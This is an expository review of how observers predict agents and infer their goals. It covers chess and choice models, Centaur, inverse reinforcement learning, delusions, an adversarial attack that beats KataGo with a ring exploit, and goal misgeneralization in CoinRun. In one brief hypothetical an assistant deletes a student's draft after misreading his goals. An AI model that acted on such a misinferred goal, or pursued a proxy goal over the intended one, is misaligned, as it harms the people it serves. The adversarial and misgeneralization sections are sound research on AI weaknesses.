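Maia has the structure of a self-taught chess engine, but it was trained to predict the next human move instead of the best one. It has nine versions, each trained on 12 million games between players of similar strength. Their accuracy across the nine levels ranged from 46 to nearly 53 per cent, and each version did best on players close to the level it was trained on. The versions trained on the weakest and the strongest players predicted the same move in only 65 per cent of positions. Weaker players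 therefore tend to prefer different moves, rather than just making the strong player's choices with more noise.

Letting Maia look ahead before answering lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Maia also predicted human moves better than Leela in positions where the human blundered. A noisy-rational model can predict that serious blunders will be rare, but when several moves are equally bad, it can't predict which of them a person is more likely to play.

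No model could predict close to 100 per cent of moves, because, as *Maia-2* (2024) points out, even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. *Maia-2* replaces the nine versions with a single model for all levels. The model's remaining uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among four equally likely moves.

### Gambles and games

Researchers can test the noisy-rational formula directly with gambles. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices in 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier collection. Each problem offered two gambles, and participants received real money based on one of their choices. The researchers fitted models to about 9,000 of the problems and tested the models on the rest.

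One of their models combined the noisy-rational formula with expected utility. They used a neural network to learn how much utility people get from each amount of money. The resulting curve was much like those economists had proposed, with each extra dollar adding less utility than the one before. The model correctly predicted which gamble most participants chose in 81.4 per cent of the test problems. When the model also allowed for people misjudging probabilities, this rose to 82.3 per cent. A neural network that could use any information about the two gambles in any way reached 84.8 per cent.

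So a model that makes no assumption about rationality agreed with the majority on only about three more problems per hundred. This comparison hides some of the difference, since it counts a gamble favoured by 51 per cent the same as one favoured by 99. Still, the figures suggest that people's choices between gambles mostly follow expected utility, once we allow for how they value money.

Peterson and colleagues found that the free network did better mainly because how people value one gamble depends on what the other offers. The models differed most on two kinds of problem, including those where every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other. Suppose the first gamble pays $10 or $11 and the second pays $9 or $9.50, with even chances. If utility is measured in dollars and β is 0.1, the difference of $1.25 gives the first gamble a probability of only 53 per cent. The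 formula gives the same figure for any other pair with that difference, even if the two are hard to compare, but here the better gamble is obvious. The researchers then built a model that switches between two utility curves and two ways of weighting probabilities, and treats these obvious cases separately. It reached 84.2 per cent, so most of what the free network had learned could be expressed in a theory about what people value.

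The amount of noise also varies with difficulty when people play against each other. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, recorded 93,460 decisions in 2,416 simple games. In each game, two players each chose between two options at the same time, and the payoffs depended on both choices. The researchers scored each theory on a scale where 0 was random guessing and 100 was a neural network trained on the same data.

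Nash equilibrium, the standard theory of ideally rational players, assumes that each player's choice is the best reply to the other's, and it scored 22. A noisy-rational model scored 82 by assuming that each player dislikes risk, expects the other to choose at random, and usually picks the better reply. The score rose to 96 when the researchers let the noise differ from game to game and modeled players as thinking one step further about their opponents.

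People chose more randomly in games with features that make the best reply hard to find. An index of these features also weakly predicted how long people took to answer and, in a second experiment, how unsure they said they were. A predictor therefore shouldn't treat β as a fixed trait of a person, because the same player will have a higher β in an easy game than in a confusing one.

In the fitted model, players also expect their opponents' choices to be far noisier than their own. The parameter averaged about 9.3 for players' own choices and 1.1 for the choices they expected from their opponents. If this is right, people underestimate how sensibly others will act.

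### Centaur

Maia predicts only chess moves. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to predict human choices in any psychological experiment that can be written out in words. They built their model, Centaur, by further training Meta's language model Llama on transcripts of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than ten million choices.

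Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. On the logarithmic score, Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before the extra training and 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with about 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them.

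Centaur also did well when the researchers changed the story in a familiar task. One experiment in its training used a story about spaceships looking for treasure. When people did the same task with a story about magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialised model 0.61 (lower is better). The evidence is weaker for logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training. On questions from a law school admission test, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92. But such questions normally have five answers, and if these did, giving each answer an equal probability would have scored 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

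Critics doubt that Centaur succeeds by understanding what people are trying to do. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four of the tasks it predicted best, leaving only the record of what each participant had seen and chosen. They also tried replacing the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. A system that followed the order would have stopped predicting human choices, but Centaur still did better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When only the sequence of choices was left, it did better on two of the four. An earlier paper, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, reported much the same result after removing only the crucial part of the instructions.

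Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on patterns in the answers, such as how often people repeat their last choice. But it predicted best with the original instructions, so it makes some use of them. A researcher quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* says that four tasks aren't enough to refute the wider project.

Patterns like these can be enough to predict the next choice but not to produce a series of choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with a task in which one of two options pays off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the two swap halfway through. A model that just repeats a person's last choice will be right on most trials. If it has to generate the choices itself, it keeps choosing the same option long after that option has become the worse one.

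A standard model of this task combines noisy rationality with learning. The agent has an estimate V of what each option is worth, and after each result *r* (1 for a reward, 0 for none) it changes the estimate for the option it chose to

V + α(*r* − V),

where α is the speed of learning. It then chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × V). With α = 0.5, β = 2.5 and both estimates starting at 0.5, one reward raises V to 0.75 and the chance of choosing that option again to 65 per cent. After the swap, each failure halves V, so the agent soon tries the other option.

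When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, it switched only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Llama was worse than Centaur at predicting single choices but behaved more like the learning model.

They found a similar gap in a task where people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted people's choices well but didn't show this pattern in its own choices. Binz and colleagues had run Centaur on the same task and found that it explored and earned about as much as people do, so the result may depend on what one measures. Centaur hadn't been trained on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where people have to discover a hidden rule that changes without warning, and the specialised model was better than Centaur at both predicting and producing choices on it.

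Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of thinking at all. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a system can match people's answers without reaching them the way people do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough regularity, whether or not it came from people. Someone who only wants forecasts can accept both points, but then can't use Centaur's accuracy as evidence for or against human rationality.

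Researchers have begun to use Centaur in place of participants. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents develop theories of choice from experiments in which Centaur simulates 25 people at a time. The researchers then test the theories in fifty experiments with Centaur and ten with people, and they write in their subtitle that such theories "can generalize to humans". Namazova and colleagues had warned that Centaur wasn't yet reliable enough for this kind of work. Testing the theories on people is a good safeguard, because the evidence for a theory that passes doesn't depend on how faithfully Centaur imitated them.

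### Records in place of rationality

Maia, the free network for gambles and Centaur all predict people without assuming that they are rational, and all three did better overall than the competing models that did assume it. This supports Fodor and Lepore's view that dependable regularities are enough for prediction. The gain from relying on them was about 12 percentage points over Stockfish in chess, but only three over noisy expected utility in gambles.

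The gain also depends on having many records of people doing similar things. Peterson and colleagues found that the more freedom they gave a model, the more data it needed. Their noisy-rational model could learn its utility curve from a quarter of the problems. Their final theory, which kept the idea that people weigh their possible winnings, did better than the free network when data were scarce. Each version of Maia needed 12 million games. A newly invented game has no records, so a predictor has to work from the players' aims, as she did with the newsboy in the flood.

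## Inferring goals from mistaken behaviour

A predictor who reasons from a player's goals can often learn those goals only by watching the player act. If the player's mistakes follow a pattern, the predictor may attribute them to a goal the player doesn't have.

The usual method is Bayes' rule. The observer lists the goals the agent might have and gives each a starting probability. She then uses a model of how the agent chooses to work out how probable the observed acts would be under each goal, and calculates

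P(goal | acts) = P(acts | goal) × P(goal) / Σ P(acts | *g*) × P(*g*),

where the sum runs over every goal *g* on her list. Her assumptions about the agent's rationality all go into P(acts | goal). She can't do without them, since behaviour alone doesn't separate an agent's planner from its reward function.

### A dieter in a doughnut shop

Suppose a man on a diet walks into a doughnut shop, and the observer starts with even odds on whether he prefers salad or doughnuts. In her model, someone who prefers salad goes into a doughnut shop on 10 per cent of the days he passes one, and someone who prefers doughnuts on 90 per cent. The probability that he prefers doughnuts is then

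0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

If her model allows for temptation, so that a salad-lover goes in 60 per cent of the time, the same visit gives a probability of only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If she gives the two models equal weight because she can't decide between them, she should expect a salad-lover to go in 35 per cent of the time, and the probability is 0.72.

More observation doesn't necessarily correct a bad model. Suppose the man does prefer salad but gives in to temptation 60 per cent of the time, and the observer sees him go in on six days out of ten.

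| Observer's model | P(doughnuts) after one visit | P(doughnuts) after ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Salad-lovers go in 10% of the time | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Salad-lovers go in 60% of the time | 0.60 | 0.04 |

In the first model, each day he walks past cancels a day he goes in. That leaves two extra visits, each of which multiplies the odds that he loves doughnuts by nine. In the second model, the four days he walked past far outweigh the six visits, because a doughnut-lover would hardly ever walk past.

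A careful observer might notice that the first model fits the record poorly, because a doughnut-lover who goes in 90 per cent of the time has only about a 1 per cent chance of going in on exactly six days out of ten. But the observer can notice this only because her list of possible goals is so short. If she added a third goal, such as liking salad and doughnuts about equally, the first model would fit the record well and she would have no reason to consider temptation.

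### Building in temptation and false belief

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) worked out a fuller version of this case in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Alice sets off along the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Her route doesn't make sense if she wanted the café, because she stopped at the doughnut shop, or if she wanted a doughnut all along, because another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started.

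Alice's behaviour does make sense if she discounts the future hyperbolically, multiplying the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* sets how impatient she is. People who discount this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but then take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

An observer can use Alice's lapse to infer how much she values the café relative to a doughnut. As a made-up example, let *k* be 1, with the café 7 steps from the start and the nearer doughnut shop 4 steps. Let *C* and *D* be what the café and a doughnut are worth to her. She sets off for the café only if *C*/8 is more than *D*/5, so *C* must be more than 1.6 times *D*. At the closest point of her route, the second doughnut shop is 1 step away and the café is 3. She gives in there only if *D*/2 is more than *C*/4, so *C* must be less than twice *D*. The café is therefore worth between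 1.6 and 2 times as much to her as a doughnut.

Alice is "naive" because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. Evans and colleagues contrast her with Beth, who has similar tastes but knows her weakness and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Beth's detour could also mean that she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. Their program uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of many different combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and random noise.

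They compared the program with people in three experiments. In the first, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had chosen the café twice before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program ranked the explanations similarly. Temptation ranks lower here because it explains the route only for a narrow range of tastes, like the range from 1.6 to 2 above.

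In the third experiment, fifty people saw three episodes in which the same walker ended up at the doughnut shop twice and the café once, and were asked directly which she preferred. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the people agreed. With a margin of error of 7 percentage points, that result is compatible with an even split. It is still evidence that people don't simply assume that someone prefers whatever she chooses most often, as a program that didn't account for temptation did.

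All three experiments test whether the program agrees with human observers, who could be wrong about the walker. Evans and colleagues say the field needs another standard. The program also considers only the errors its designers thought of. If the walker went into the doughnut shop because she misread a sign, the program would have to explain her visit some other way.

### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

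Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give an example of an observer assuming the wrong bias. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks. Because he underestimated the work, he misses the deadline even after several long nights. An observer who blames impatience, as with Alice, might conclude that he enjoys writing all night. A computer assistant that acted on this conclusion might delete his draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

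They therefore tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. The simulated agents moved around small grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were optimal, while others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and each kind had versions with and without noise. The researchers inferred each agent's rewards, computed the best policy for those rewards, and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward that policy would earn.

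| How the observer gets the planner | Average over 12 agents | Optimal agent | Noisy-rational agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the agent is optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Assumes the agent is noisy-rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
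| Learns planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

On average, learning the planner was better than assuming either of the standard models. However, the network was only an approximate planner. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planner built for an optimal agent, the result for the optimal agent rose to 98 per cent. The exact planner also did better than the learned ones on all the biased agents without noise, even though it did not account for their biases. But it did very badly on some of the noisy agents, with results under 9 per cent for two of them.

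The network that learned everything from scratch (bottom row) best predicted what agents would do. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72 per cent of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the network that started from an optimal planner. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless, so an observer can't check whether she has understood what someone wants just by testing how well she predicts his behaviour.

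One of the two methods that worked relied on 7,000 examples in which the researchers supplied the true rewards, and the other relied on an initial assumption that the agent was close to optimal. Both assumed that an agent plans the same way in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. They didn't test the methods on people.

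### Plans that stop too early

A third approach explains mistakes by the limits on an agent's planning. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) point out that 18-month-old infants will help an adult whose plan they have just seen fail, so the infants must be able to infer a goal the adult never reached.

In the main test, an agent walks through a maze to fetch one of three gems. Each key opens one door and then disappears. In one case, the agent wants the blue gem and uses its first key on a door that takes it closer, but it needed to collect two other keys first and can no longer reach the gem. A model that assumes goals are always achievable can't explain this mistake, but a model of a short-sighted planner can.

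The simulated agent examines a limited number of future positions, follows a plan to the most promising one it has found, and then plans again. The limit varies randomly each time it plans. The observer's program keeps a set of guesses, each combining a goal with a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that match what the agent does next.

In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal at intervals along ten paths. Their average judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with those of the program with limited planning, and 0.51 with those of a noisy-rational program. The two programs differed most clearly when an agent turned back to fetch a key it had passed. People then changed their minds about which gem it wanted, and the limited-planning program's estimate changed too. The noisy-rational program still rated the old goal as more likely, because in its model a step back could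 easily be a random slip.

A program can agree with people and still be wrong about the goal. After three quarters of a path, the limited-planning program identified the correct gem 74 per cent of the time, and a noisy-rational program did so 80 per cent of the time. The noisy-rational program had an advantage, because it was given the whole path in advance to make its calculations manageable. On paths produced by five human players, the limited-planning program was right 79 per cent of the time. It always chose from a short list of goals, three in this maze and at most twenty in the other tests, whereas a real person could want almost anything.

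*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) estimates how much planning each agent does. In one example, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one and heads for the orange star when the route is easy to find. When the route is equally long but harder to find, it goes to the blue star. The noisy-rational formula can't explain the change, because it depends only on how good each option is, not on how hard that is to work out. An observer using the formula might think the agent's preferences had changed. Someone who knew that the agent can plan only a few steps ahead could help it by pointing out the first turn towards the orange star.

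The method of estimating budgets predicted 44 per cent of an agent's moves in a maze with five exits, while a noisy-rational model predicted 20 per cent. But the researchers had generated those moves from their own model, so the result shows only that the method works when its assumptions are true. The results with people were much closer. In chess, the method predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, while a rival that varied how far players rely on first impressions predicted 43.8 per cent. In a game where one person describes a colour for another to pick out, estimating budgets was no better overall than estimating noise.

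The estimates are more impressive than the predictions. Jacob and colleagues found that the inferred amount of planning was greater for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time per move, as it should be if it measures something real. But they told the program that chess players want to win, so the experiment tests whether it can infer people's limits, not their goals.

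### Acts that make sense to someone who forgets

People also act strangely because they have forgotten something. Someone looking for his phone may search several places where it couldn't be, because he has lost track of where he last used it. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models such a person as acting sensibly on what he remembers.

Their simulated agent starts in a corridor. A room at one end contains an object, and at the other end the corridor splits towards two exits, only one of which is marked with the same object. The agent has to look in the room, remember what it saw and walk to the matching exit. At each step, it has a fixed chance of losing each of its memories of the object. The researchers trained a separate policy for each rate of forgetting:

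- With perfect memory, the agent looks once and goes straight to the right exit.
- With a 40 per cent chance of forgetting, it looks for longer first, to collect several memories of the object.
- With a 70 per cent chance, it sometimes turns round halfway and goes back to check.
- With no memory at all, it doesn't bother to look and picks an exit at random.

An observer who assumed the agents had perfect memory might conclude that the third likes the room and that the fourth doesn't care which exit it reaches, though all four have the same goal.

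The researchers then reversed the model to infer the rate of forgetting from the agent's movements. The average error fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps and by 95 per cent within 78. They also trained a computer assistant to use these estimates. It mostly left alone agents with good memories, reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones which way to go, since they would have forgotten a reminder at once.

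These are good results in an easy setting. The observer knew the agent's goal, the layout of the maze and how memories decay, and had to choose among only eleven possible decay rates. Zhu, Katt and Kaski accept that real memory is probably more complicated. In a harder case, the observer wouldn't know the goal either, and would have to decide whether someone who keeps returning to a room has forgotten what is in it or enjoys being there.

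### Human judgements in the training of language models

Companies that build AI language models face the same problem on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward function to their choices, and the language model learns to give answers with a high reward. Developers usually fit the reward function using the noisy-rational formula with a single β for everyone. If people's choices are biased, the language model learns to produce biased answers.

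Horter and colleagues try to prevent this by lowering β for judgements that a second language model flags as possibly biased. Suppose three out of four judgements favour a biased answer. With a single β, the reward function that fits best gives the biased answer an advantage of ln 3 / β, or about 1.1/β. Changing β changes the size of this advantage, but the biased answer always keeps it. If β differs between judgements, the best fit favours the unbiased answer when β for the one unbiased judgement is more than three times β for each biased one.

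The researchers tested models on questions that tend to provoke 29 kinds of bias. A model with no extra training chose the unbiased answer 42.4 per cent of the time. After training on judgements of which three-quarters were biased, models with a fixed β chose it less than 2 per cent of the time, while the model with a varying β chose it 67.6 per cent of the time. When the training data contained five biased judgements for every unbiased one, the varying-β model's score fell to 53.5 per cent.

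The method works only where the second model can detect the bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases the model detected more than 85 per cent of the time, but hardly changed for the four it detected less than 55 per cent of the time. The researchers had also labelled 20 examples of each bias to find where the second model was consistently wrong, and reversed its answers there.

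They simulated the biased judgements, so it is not yet known how well the method works on real ones. They also mention that the method could be paternalistic, since it discounts what people say they prefer. Such discounting is easier to justify for the conjunction fallacy, where probability theory determines the right answer, than for the man in the doughnut shop. Treating his visit as a lapse, and so giving it little weight, already assumes that he prefers salad.

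### What a wrong model costs

All these methods need some model of the agent, and the model will never be exactly right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the standard models are known to be wrong in most applications. In practice, then, an observer needs to know which errors in the model it can tolerate.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) defines precisely when an observer's model is robust to a mistake about how the agent plans. Let *g* be the planner the agent uses, *f* the planner the observer assumes, and *R*\* the true reward function. The observer sees the policy *g*(*R*\*) and infers some reward function *R* for which *f*(*R*) = *g*(*R*\*). The model is robust to the mistake if every such *R* is within a chosen distance *ε* of *R*\*. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) set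 out to find the exact conditions under which each standard model is robust to such mistakes.

Most models don't tolerate a wrong value for *γ*, the weight an agent gives to a reward one step later. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves this for any model that can't detect penalties cancelled by later rewards. In the earlier example of the indifferent robot, a penalty of 9 for turning left and a reward of 10 in the left-hand room cancel if *γ* is 0.9, so an observer who uses that value may settle on these numbers. If *γ* is really 0.8, the reward is worth only 8 at the fork, so these numbers wrongly imply that the robot prefers to turn right. A penalty of 9,000 and a reward of 10,000 would fit the observer's model equally well, but the error would be a thousand times larger.

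The paper proves a similar result for an observer who is wrong about how actions lead to outcomes, such as one who doesn't know that a floor is slippery.

A small error in a model of someone's behaviour can cause a large error in the values inferred from it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how errors in the model of a person affect the inferred reward, and the noisy-rational formula provides a simple illustration. Suppose that β is 1 and an agent's values would lead it to take the worse of two options once in 10,000 choices. The better option is then worth 9.2 units more. If the agent also picks the wrong option by accident about once in a hundred choices, and the observer doesn't allow for these slips, she will infer a difference of only about 4.6, half the true strength of the preference.

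The harm from misjudging an agent's rationality also depends on the direction of the error. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, treating an optimal agent as noisy reduced the reward earned from 87 to 74 per cent of the maximum. Treating a noisy agent as optimal reduced it from 91 to under 9 per cent. An observer who allows for no mistakes has to explain every mistake as serving some goal. These results suggest that an observer who is unsure how reliable an agent is should allow for some noise.

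### When a bias helps the observer

Mistakes can also make goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person near a dangerous hole, with one reward above and another below. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so only the optimist's move shows which reward that is.

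Suppose the observer starts with even odds on which reward is larger. Watching the rational person leaves the odds even, because he would have done the same in both cases. If she watches the optimist instead, and knows that he is one, she can work out which reward is larger from a single step. Alice's lapse was informative in the same way. Because Alice gave in, the observer can put both a lower and an upper limit on how much the café was worth to her compared with a doughnut. If Alice had walked past the doughnut shop, the observer would have learned only that the café was worth at least twice as much to her as a doughnut.

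This advantage disappears if the observer is wrong about the bias. An observer who thinks the optimist has judged the danger correctly will conclude that he values the reward enough to risk falling in. If she tries to help him, she may lead him closer to the hole.

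## Bugs and breakdowns

An observer who knows that someone is impatient or forgetful can still explain that person's actions by what they want. Other failures can't be explained this way. If a glitch makes a chess computer play a random move, nobody can learn anything about its goals from that move. A predictor therefore needs to know when to consider how an agent works instead of what it believes and wants.

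### When to change stance

According to Dennett's *Intentional Systems*, a predictor who finds a design flaw can turn to the design stance, but only the physical stance can predict a breakdown. For example, if a faulty line of code makes a chess program ignore knights on the edge of the board, a programmer who has read the code can predict the blunders from the design stance.

The change can also be gradual. Dennett imagines a creature that infers *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" on some subjects but not others. A predictor can drop the general rule and list the subjects on which the creature follows it. As she finds more imperfections, the list grows and predictions become more cumbersome, until she is predicting from the creature's design and no longer assuming that it is rational. Dennett thinks people sometimes treat the insane this way. His example is an asylum attendant managing a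 patient who obsessively resists every suggestion.

This example is less clear than Dennett suggests. If the attendant gets the patient to put on his coat by telling him not to, she still relies on him to understand her, know where the coat is and be able to put it on. Her prediction includes one odd regularity, that he does what he is told not to do, but otherwise depends on his beliefs and competence.

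### Delusions

Delusions seem like breakdowns that should make it impossible to predict people from their beliefs. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti discusses a man who said he had a nuclear reactor inside him, and a woman who said she was always pregnant and giving birth to a series of Messiahs. An interpreter who assumes rationality might decide that they don't mean it literally. The man could mean that he feels something is wrong with him, and the woman could mean that she is willing to bear Messiahs if God asks her to.

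Bortolotti objects that these readings make the rest of their behaviour harder to understand. The man worried about the reactor and was frustrated when people didn't believe him, which would be strange if he were speaking metaphorically. The woman felt privileged, as someone might if she believed she had already given birth to Messiahs. Bortolotti concludes that we can explain and predict behaviour from a belief even if the person has no good evidence for it and won't give it up when the evidence is against it.

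She had also used delusions in *Intentionality without Rationality* (2005) to attack the argument that we can interpret someone as having irrational beliefs only if that person is generally rational. The two cases give her weaker support here. Anyone who really had a reactor inside him would have reason to worry, so the man was responding sensibly to an absurd belief. A predictor can stop assuming that his beliefs on this subject fit the evidence and still assume that he reacts to those beliefs in ordinary ways. Both cases were also explained after the event, and nobody tested a forecast.

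In another of Bortolotti's cases, a young woman called LT believed that a fellow student loved her, although they had never spoken. She thought he sent her messages through the television and car licence plates. When he told her on the phone that he didn't intend to marry her, she decided that the man on the phone was someone else. A predictor who thought LT was merely misinformed would have expected the call to change her mind. One who knew that she wouldn't give up the belief could have expected her to explain the call away, but probably couldn't have predicted what her explanation would be.

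Some philosophers doubt that delusions are beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Eric Schwitzgebel's view that they are in-between states, because they produce only some of the behaviour we expect from a belief. Critics reply that delusions help explain and predict action, as beliefs do. If Schwitzgebel is right, a predictor also has to learn which parts of a person's behaviour the delusion affects.

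### A fault in strong Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program to play against it.

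A program so weak that amateurs beat it won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the Go program KataGo, even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, more than enough to beat the best human players. From the intentional stance, we would expect KataGo to win, because its goal is to win, it can see the whole board, and it is much better than any human at finding good moves.

KataGo misjudges whether a large group of its own stones is safe when the group forms a ring. It fails to protect the group and loses the game when the group is captured. Amateurs easily see the danger. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

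Searching further helped KataGo, but it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

Wang and colleagues had already found and fixed a simpler fault. When KataGo played without searching ahead, it sometimes passed too early and ended the game while it was behind. After they added a rule against this, the program that had exploited the fault lost all 1,000 games.

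The ring fault has been much harder to repair. In December 2022, KataGo's developers added a small share of practice games that start from positions with rings. The original attacking program then won none of its 50 games against a version from May 2023, but it started winning again after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other repairs. One alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. The other was a new program built with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. The table combines results from both papers and from *Beyond the Board*, another account of the later research.

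| Program | Positions examined per move | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same version | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2023, after practice with rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, after more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, after still more practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
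| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The table shows that none of the repairs was complete. It doesn't show whether KataGo was getting better or worse over time, because the researchers trained a new attacker for each repaired program.

Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues say that humans see only subtle differences between the variations and find them all about equally easy to defend against. But a program that had learned to handle one variation often failed on another, so an observer who judged similarity by human standards would have wrongly expected the repairs to work.

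Nobody has fully explained the fault. KataGo's developer suggested that its type of network learns to judge a group's safety from local features, which doesn't work for larger groups. But the vision transformer, a different type of network, had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues think a more likely cause is that the programs learn by playing only against themselves. For now, people predict the fault because they have seen it happen.

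### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues describe a failure in which an agent kept its skill but the observer was wrong about its goal. They trained the agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

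If we think the agent wants the coin, it seems to have become strangely careless. Its behaviour makes sense if its goal is to reach the wall or to keep moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

Counting coins alone could have hidden the mistake. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The small difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, the result might have suggested that the trained agent wanted the coin but wasn't very good at getting it.

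As with the robot that always turned left, two goals led to the same behaviour until the surroundings changed. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when they placed it randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels.

However, one component of the agent doesn't fit the new goal. It estimates how much reward is still to come, and its estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall. An observer who looked only at this component would have predicted that the agent would stop there.

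*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in two ways. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed the partner and collected penalties, even though it could observe the penalties. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. We can predict where the agent will go next in the first case by supposing that its goal is to follow its partner, but no other goal helps us predict its behaviour in the second.

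Langosco and colleagues turn this distinction into a calculation. They compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be under an arbitrary rule. For the first probability, they average over every square in their small grid that the agent could be trying to reach. They then apply Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. The probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was over 99.9 per cent for one that walked to where its target used to be, and about 7 per cent for one that got lost when it started from a new place. They say the method quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where it is also hard to decide which goals to include.

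### A test for failed predictions

When an agent does something unexpected, a predictor can try three explanations in turn:

1. **Ignorance.** She gives the agent the fact it seems to lack. If the error disappears, she only needs to correct her list of its beliefs. A friend who is about to leave for the station will change her plans once she hears about the strike.
2. **A wrong goal.** If the error persists, she looks for another goal that the behaviour serves well. Some goal will always fit what the agent has already done, so she has to use it to predict what the agent will do in a new situation. "Move right" passed this test when the agent ran through the wall.
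3. **A bug.** If she finds no such goal and the error recurs under one narrow condition, she treats that condition as an exception and keeps her other predictions.

KataGo's error is a bug by this test. Missing information can't explain it, because KataGo had the whole board in view. A goal of losing whenever it has a ring doesn't explain it either, because KataGo could then have resigned, and its own estimates showed it winning.

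LT's delusion follows the same pattern. The phone call didn't correct it, and it was limited to one subject. Bortolotti suggests that believing she was loved may have protected LT from low mood after a painful break-up. Even if that is right, we couldn't have used it to predict that she would mistake the caller for another man. The fault was in how she formed one belief, and we can still use that belief to predict what she felt and did.

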